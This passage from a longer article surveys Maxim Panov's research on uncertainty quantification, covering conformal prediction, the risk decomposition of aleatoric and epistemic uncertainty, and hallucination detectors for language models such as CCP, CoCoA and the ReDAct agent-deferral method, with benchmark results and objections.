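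They then tested RCP on 12 public datasets where the model has to predict several numbers at once. They measured "worst-slab coverage", the coverage in the worst slice of the input space that still contains a fifth of the data. The target was 90%. Averaged over the datasets, RCP raised worst-slab coverage from 78% to 88% for one existing method (PCP) and from 79% to 88% for another (DCP). On one dataset, RCP did not improve DCP, which stayed at 87.7%.

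RCP made the sets smaller for typical inputs on most datasets, but larger on average, because it produces very large sets for the hardest inputs, as it arguably should. A competing method by Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès reached similar worst-slab coverage but had to solve an optimisation problem for every new input. On one dataset, their method took about two and a half hours, compared with 0.6 seconds for RCP, and on two others it found no solution. More recently, *ReCIRC* (2026) applied rectification to a wider class of losses, with missing the true answer as a special case.

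### Many uncertainty measures from one decomposition

Conformal prediction doesn't distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Researchers have proposed many measures of each, often without a common definition. *From Risk to Uncertainty* derives many of these measures from the expected loss. Nikita Kotelevskii, Vladimir Kondratyev, Martin Takáč, Eric Moulines and Panov presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025. It grew out of the 2024 paper by Kotelevskii and Panov.

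Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and a model predicts 0.9. The Brier score is a loss that adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for what happened, 0 for what didn't). The model's expected loss is 0.50. A forecaster who knew the true chance would still have an expected loss of 0.42, because the weather itself is uncertain. This part, called the Bayes risk, is aleatoric. The other 0.08, the excess risk, comes from the model's ignorance and is epistemic. In symbols,

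R(η̂ | x) = R(η | x) + [R(η̂ | x) − R(η | x)],

where R is the expected loss for input x, η the true probabilities and η̂ the predicted ones. NUQ used the same split for the chance of a wrong answer. Kotelevskii and Panov worked it out for all strictly proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster can minimise on average only by reporting the true probabilities. The excess risk is then always a Bregman divergence, a general kind of distance between probabilities. For the Brier score, it is the squared distance between η and η̂.

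The true probabilities are unknown, so a user has to estimate them, for example with an ensemble of networks, and different choices of estimate give different measures. If two networks predict 0.9 and 0.5 for rain, their average is 0.7. Measuring each prediction's distance from this average gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.08. Measuring the predictions' distances from each other, with each also paired with itself, gives 0.16. With logarithmic loss instead of the Brier score, the first calculation gives BALD and the second gives EPKL, two measures that were already in use. Using the average for both η and η̂ gives zero, however much the networks' predictions differ.

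The framework relates the measures to one another but doesn't show which is best. Kotelevskii and Panov tested them on ensembles of 20 networks, again using ROC AUC on a scale of 0 to 100. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the excess risk was better than the Bayes risk at detecting blurred versions of the same images (87.8 against 84.4). But for networks trained on CIFAR-100, it was much worse at detecting house numbers (74.0 against 84.9), although unfamiliar images should be the clearest case of epistemic uncertainty. Kotelevskii and Panov suggest that the framework breaks down here. If a classifier is trained only on cats and dogs, there is no true probability that a picture of a pigeon shows a cat, so the excess risk has no clear meaning. They recommend the total risk when the kind of input is unknown, since it did reasonably well in every test.

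### Collaborators and editorial work

Moulines, a statistician at École Polytechnique and MBZUAI, was working with Panov before the move. Their first joint paper listed in dblp, *MetFlow* (2020), combines Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational inference, two ways of approximating a posterior distribution. Kotelevskii was also an author. The table lists each person's affiliations, where available, from papers of the years shown, and the year of their first joint paper with Panov in dblp.

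| Co-author | Affiliation | First joint paper | Joint work includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Moulines | École Polytechnique and MBZUAI (2025) | 2020 | Bayesian computation, conformal prediction |
| Nikita Kotelevskii | Skoltech (2024) | 2020 | NUQ, risk decomposition |
| Alexander Fishkov | MBZUAI and Skoltech (2025) | 2021 | NUQ, RCP |
| Vincent Plassier | Lagrange Center, Paris (2025) | 2023 | DP-FedCP, RCP |
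| Martin Takáč | MBZUAI | 2023 | Federated learning, risk decomposition |
| Mohsen Guizani | MBZUAI (2025) | 2025 | RCP |

Not all of these people belong to Panov's group, and his staff page doesn't list the group's members. Plassier, for example, worked on RCP as a doctoral student of Moulines and then as a research engineer in Paris. Fishkov may be a member, but his MBZUAI affiliation doesn't establish that, since Moulines and Guizani are also affiliated with MBZUAI. The clearest link is with Rubashevskii, a co-author of the DP-FedCP paper, whose thesis Panov supervised. Panov also works on language models with a largely separate team that includes Shelmanov and Timothy Baldwin.

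Panov is an associate editor of the Journal of Statistical Planning and Inference, according to MBZUAI. He also co-edited the proceedings of the 2023 and 2024 conferences on Analysis of Images, Social Networks and Texts, held in Yerevan and Bishkek.

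## Detecting false statements by language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and adds one of the likely ones. No step checks whether the sentence is true, so an invented fact can read as smoothly as a real one. Researchers call an invented fact of this kind a hallucination.

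Panov came to this problem through his work with Artem Shelmanov and Alexander Panchenko. They began with text classifiers, models such as BERT that sort texts into a few categories, and published work on the uncertainty of these models at the EACL conference in 2021 and at ACL in 2022. A classifier makes only one choice per text, but writing an answer requires a choice for every token. Multiplying the token probabilities, the obvious way to score the whole answer, favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a ten-token answer 0.35. Perplexity, another common score, corrects for length by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities.

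### LM-Polygraph and its benchmark

By 2023 there were many such scores, and research groups tested their own in different ways. *LM-Polygraph* (Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues, 2023) presented a software library for computing them through a single interface. A developer can load a model, choose a method and get a score in about a dozen lines of code. By late 2025 the library contained more than 40 methods.

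The same people recur in most of the later work. Shelmanov and Panov worked on the library, the benchmark, the paper on claim-conditioned probability (described below) and a later method, CoCoA. Timothy Baldwin, of MBZUAI and the University of Melbourne, is a co-author of the first three, and Preslav Nakov, who heads MBZUAI's department of natural language processing, is a co-author of the last three. Ekaterina Fadeeva is the first author of the library paper and the paper on claim-conditioned probability. She shares first authorship of the benchmark with Roman Vashurin and Artem Vazhentsev. Vashurin also shares first authorship of CoCoA with Maiya Goloburda.

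One use of an uncertainty score is selective generation, in which a program shows an answer only if its score is below a threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know". Panov gave an example in *Uncertainty Quantification for Generative Language Models* (2025), a talk at a workshop of the EMNLP conference. In it, withholding 30% of the answers raises the accuracy of those shown from 80% to 95%. With 200 questions, the program would withhold 33 wrong answers and 27 right ones.

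The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well a score selects which answers to withhold. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right. Withholding a random half leaves the accuracy at 60%, while a perfect score would raise it to 100%. A score that raises it to 78% achieves 18 of the possible 40 points of improvement, a ratio of 0.45. PRR makes the same comparison over a range of withholding rates, using the areas between the accuracy curves. Random selection gets 0, perfect selection gets 1, and selection that tends to withhold the better answers gets a negative value.

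*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare about 30 methods on question answering, translation and summarization. The best method depended heavily on the length of the answer. The table gives the PRR of three methods, averaged over two models with 7 and 12 billion parameters.

| Length of answer in characters | Product of token probabilities | Comparing sampled answers (DegMat) | Asking the model whether its answer is true |
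|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.74 | −0.51 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.77 | −0.37 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.63 | −0.03 |

The simplest score is hard to beat for very short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Generating several answers and comparing them works better for long answers, but takes several times as much computation. Vashurin and colleagues criticised earlier studies for leaving out the simple score and comparing new methods with weaker ones. Asking the model did worse than chance, possibly because the models were too small to recognise gaps in their own knowledge.

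### Claim-conditioned probability

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) scores each claim in a generated text, such as a biography, rather than the text as a whole, so that readers can see which claims to check. Its method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is based on the observation that a low token probability can have three causes. The model may be undecided about which fact to mention next, such as a date or a place, or about which synonym to use, such as "doctor" or "physician". It may also not know the fact, which is the only one of the three causes that gives a reason to doubt the claim.

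To isolate it, the method takes the ten most likely words at each position and puts each in place of the word that the model chose. A small separate model then judges whether the new text implies the original, contradicts it or does neither. The score for the chosen word x is

CCP(x) = Σ P(w) over words w in M / Σ P(w) over words w in M or C,

where P(w) is the probability of w given the text so far, M contains x and the words that keep its meaning, and C contains the words that contradict it. Words that do neither drop out, since they would have started a different claim.

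One example in Panov's talk is "He died in a plane crash in 1928". The model gave "1928" a probability of only 36.5%. It gave 8.0% to "Norway", which would have made the phrase a statement about the place. The other listed alternatives were the years 1930 (21.1%), 1929 (4.0%), 1933 (2.6%), 1931 (1.0%) and 1956 (0.4%). CCP compares 1928 only with the other years. All the years together make up 65.6%, so CCP is 36.5 / 65.6, or about 56%. The model's confidence in the year is therefore higher than the raw probability suggests, though 44% of the weight is still on other years. If "doctor" and "physician" had probabilities of 50% each, CCP would be 100%, because both words are in M.

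The uncertainty of a claim is one minus the product of its words' scores, with function words such as "in" counting as 1. If a claim has three content words with scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.56, its uncertainty is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. A program can then highlight every claim whose uncertainty is above a threshold. In the team's example biography of Madonna, CCP marked an incorrect number of Grammy awards, while the ordinary probability score marked a true claim.

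For the evaluation, seven language models wrote biographies of 100 famous people. An automatic fact-checker called FactScore compared the English claims with Wikipedia, and two people checked each claim in the other languages. The table shows ROC AUC, which here is the probability that a false claim gets a higher uncertainty than a true one.

| Model and language | CCP | Best of four other methods |
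|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13B, English | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, English | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 |

CCP scored highest every time, but an AUC of 0.66 means it wrongly ranks about one in three pairs of a true and a false claim. It did worst on the two OpenAI models. For GPT-3.5, Fadeeva and colleagues suspect the cause is the limited data from OpenAI's interface, which returned only five alternatives per token. For GPT-4, they point to the small number of false claims.

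Some of the errors in the table are probably the fact-checker's, since FactScore agreed with human judges on only 77% of a sample of English claims. The later benchmark used GPT-4 to label the claims, and its labels agreed with people's on 89% to 98% of the samples. On this benchmark, CCP scored 0.74 for Mistral in English and 0.73 for Jais in Arabic, against 0.65 and 0.62 for the next best methods. In Chinese, it tied with the method of asking the model.

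Fadeeva and colleagues also compared CCP with FactScore itself, using human judgements as the standard. CCP scored 0.78 and FactScore 0.72, even though only FactScore uses Wikipedia. But the comparison appears to rest on 100 claims, most of them true, so the difference could easily be chance. FactScore was also at a disadvantage because it gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and the measure rewards fine ranking.

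The method added only 8% to the time needed to write and score the biographies, or 3% with a smaller judging model. These figures exclude the time taken to split the text into claims, which the team did with GPT-4. Shelmanov said in MBZUAI's *A new approach to identify LLM hallucinations* (2024) that the method was not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

CCP is no longer the strongest method for this task. In his talk, Panov showed results for UHead, a detector by Shelmanov and others that is trained on labelled hallucinations and uses the model's attention weights. On biographies it scored 0.66 against 0.50 for CCP, by a measure that rewards finding false claims without flagging true ones. Although trained only on biographies, it also did better than CCP on films (0.47 against 0.27) and on six other subjects. But trained detectors carry over badly to other tasks. Six that were trained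 on question answering had an average PRR between −0.06 and 0.10 on summaries and translations, where the product of token probabilities reached 0.34. CCP and other methods that need no labelled examples avoid this problem.

### CoCoA

When the goal is to score a whole answer, the benchmark points to two sources of information: the model's own probabilities and the agreement among several sampled answers. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) combined them in *CoCoA*, which they presented at NeurIPS. They start, as in Panov's work on risk decomposition, from an expected loss. Here it is the average loss from comparing an answer with the others that the model might have given. If any difference in wording costs 1, the expected loss is one minus the answer's probability. If the cost is one minus the similarity in meaning, the expected loss measures disagreement. CoCoA multiplies the second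 cost by the model's own uncertainty about its answer, which gives

U(y) = u(y) · (1/M) Σᵢ (1 − s(y, yᵢ)),

where y is the answer, u(y) its uncertainty according to the token probabilities, y₁ to y_M are further sampled answers and s is a similarity between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model writes "Paris is the capital of France" and "Toronto is the capital of Canada", each with a probability of 0.2. Then u, the negative logarithm of the probability, is 1.61 for both. The first probability is low only because the model could have phrased the same fact in other ways, and the sampled answers agree almost completely. If their average disagreement is 0.05, the score is 0.08. For the capital of Canada, the sampled answers include several cities. If their average disagreement is 0.6, the score is 0.97.

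In Panov's slides, CoCoA has a mean PRR of 0.446 over question answering, summarization and translation with Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-3 12B. This is about 45% of the gap between random and perfect selection. Perplexity, which needs no extra samples, reaches 0.414. CoCoA's advantage is largest in translation (0.506 against 0.402 for Llama) and small in question answering. On summarization with Llama, perplexity scores higher (0.354 against 0.283).

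The paper has a different result for that last case. On summaries by Llama, the version of CoCoA that uses perplexity as u scores 0.387, and perplexity alone scores 0.369. The slides list CoCoA only once, without naming the version, and their scores for the simpler methods also differ from the paper's, so the most likely explanation is a different set-up. A user who plans to summarize documents should probably try both methods first.

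Vashurin and colleagues also built CoCoA Light, a version that needs less computation. They trained a small network to predict the disagreement from the language model's internal state, so the user doesn't have to generate extra answers. The training requires no labelled examples, and the method loses little accuracy. On question answering with Llama, the PRR falls from 0.451 to 0.449, and on translation from 0.519 to 0.502.

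The expected-loss framework accepts almost any loss, so it does not by itself favor multiplying the two parts. The support for multiplying is mostly experimental, as the team also tried adding the parts and got worse results. They acknowledge that the similarity measure may miss small errors in tasks that need precise reasoning, and that varied answers are normal in creative writing and do not indicate errors.

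### ReDAct

An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step. A chatbot can tell the user that an answer is uncertain, but an agent still has to choose its next step, and a wrong one can spoil the rest of the task. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) used uncertainty to decide when a cheap model should hand a step over to an expensive one. Panov is the last author, and Baldwin, Nakov and Vashurin also took part.

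At each step the small model reasons about the situation and then proposes an action. If the perplexity of the action is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the proposal. The team set the threshold on 100 practice episodes so that this would happen about five times per episode. They used the perplexity of the action rather than that of the reasoning because it better separated good steps from bad ones, with an AUC of 0.68 versus 0.62 on 2,411 practice steps. GPT-5.2 labeled these steps.

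The main test was ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The small model, Qwen3-80B, completed 68% of 400 episodes on its own, and the large model, GPT-5.2, completed 78%. Together they completed 81%, with GPT-5.2 deciding about 15% of the steps. The pair's lead over GPT-5.2 is about as large as its standard error, which suggests that the pair did as well as GPT-5.2 alone. The whole test cost about $16 with the pair, $9 with the small model alone and roughly $45 with GPT-5.2 alone.

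In MiniGrid, where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, Qwen3-80B succeeded in 85.5% of the episodes, the pair in 95% and GPT-5.2 in 99%.

The team also deferred to the large model at random, about as often as with the uncertainty score. This gave 77% on ALFWorld and 93% on MiniGrid. Random deferral therefore accounts for about 70% of the improvement over the small model on ALFWorld and nearly 80% on MiniGrid, and the uncertainty score accounts for the rest. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that deferral by uncertainty beat random deferral for every pair of models they tried.

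The timing of the calls to the large model may explain why the extra gain is modest. On ALFWorld, most calls came late in the episode, when the large model may have been less able to correct the small model's mistakes. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as it gets deeper into a bad course of action.

### Panov's views and the main objections

In *Separating fact from fiction with uncertainty quantification* (2024), an interview with his university, MBZUAI, Panov traced his approach to his doctorate in statistics, which left him wanting to ground his methods in theory as well as improve predictions. He also wants his methods to work on existing models, as CCP, CoCoA and ReDAct do, because retraining a large network is very expensive and its developers can't foresee every use. In the longer term, he would like to design models with built-in uncertainty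 estimates.

He expects such checks to remain necessary as models improve. "Any model that is developed will have issues", he said, "and we need to have methods for solving them." He said that even the best models produce an "immense" amount of wrong information, which readers cannot tell from the correct parts. He thinks that highlighting a significant number of the doubtful passages would greatly improve trust in these systems. He does not discuss wider AI risks or regulation in the interviews or the talk, apart from remarking briefly in the talk that uncertainty quantification is useful for safety and can also improve reasoning models and agents.

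Shelmanov and Panov presented the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) at the ACL conference with Fadeeva, Vazhentsev, Vashurin and Baldwin. They described it as the first systematic introduction to these methods for text generation.

The most serious objection to this line of work is that a model can be confidently wrong. If its training data repeat a false date often enough, the false date gets a high probability and CCP does not flag it. CoCoA has the same weakness. If every sampled answer contains the same error, the disagreement is zero, so the product is also zero, whatever the token probabilities are.

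Fadeeva and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that their method is "not bullet-proof", because it reflects only the model's internal state, and that it is of little use for events after the training data end. They intend it to direct a person's attention to risky passages, not to certify the others as true. Nakov made a similar concession in his university's article about CCP, but called errors of this kind "a different kind of problem". That fairly describes what the method measures, but an unmarked error can still mislead readers, and may be more harmful if highlighting elsewhere has made the rest of the text look safe.

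Outside researchers have examined the same weakness. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) noted that many methods assume consistent answers are a sign of confidence. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, they turned this assumption into three mathematical statements with statistical tests and studied it on eight datasets. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* deals with models that repeat the same wrong answer. It reports that consistency fails as a measure of uncertainty in these cases, but that different models disagree more when the repeated answer is wrong. It proposes adding a term for epistemic uncertainty, calculated by comparing the answers of a few models of similar size.

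The other objection, a practical one, is that CCP and CoCoA need token probabilities, and CoCoA Light also needs the model's internal state, but companies often provide only the finished text. Piatrashyn and colleagues reply that commercial services do supply token probabilities for most models of the size they used. ReDAct needs them only from the small model, so the large one doesn't have to provide them.

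In his talk, Panov recommends checking a closed model, when no other model is used, by comparing several of its sampled answers if the budget allows, and otherwise by asking it how confident it is. The benchmark supports this only in part. With GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models, comparing samples worked clearly better on two sets of factual and conversational questions, but asking for a confidence level worked better on multiple-choice questions. Comparing samples can also miss errors that a closed model repeats consistently. Comparing answers from different models could help, since it requires only their text, but the user then has to run several models.
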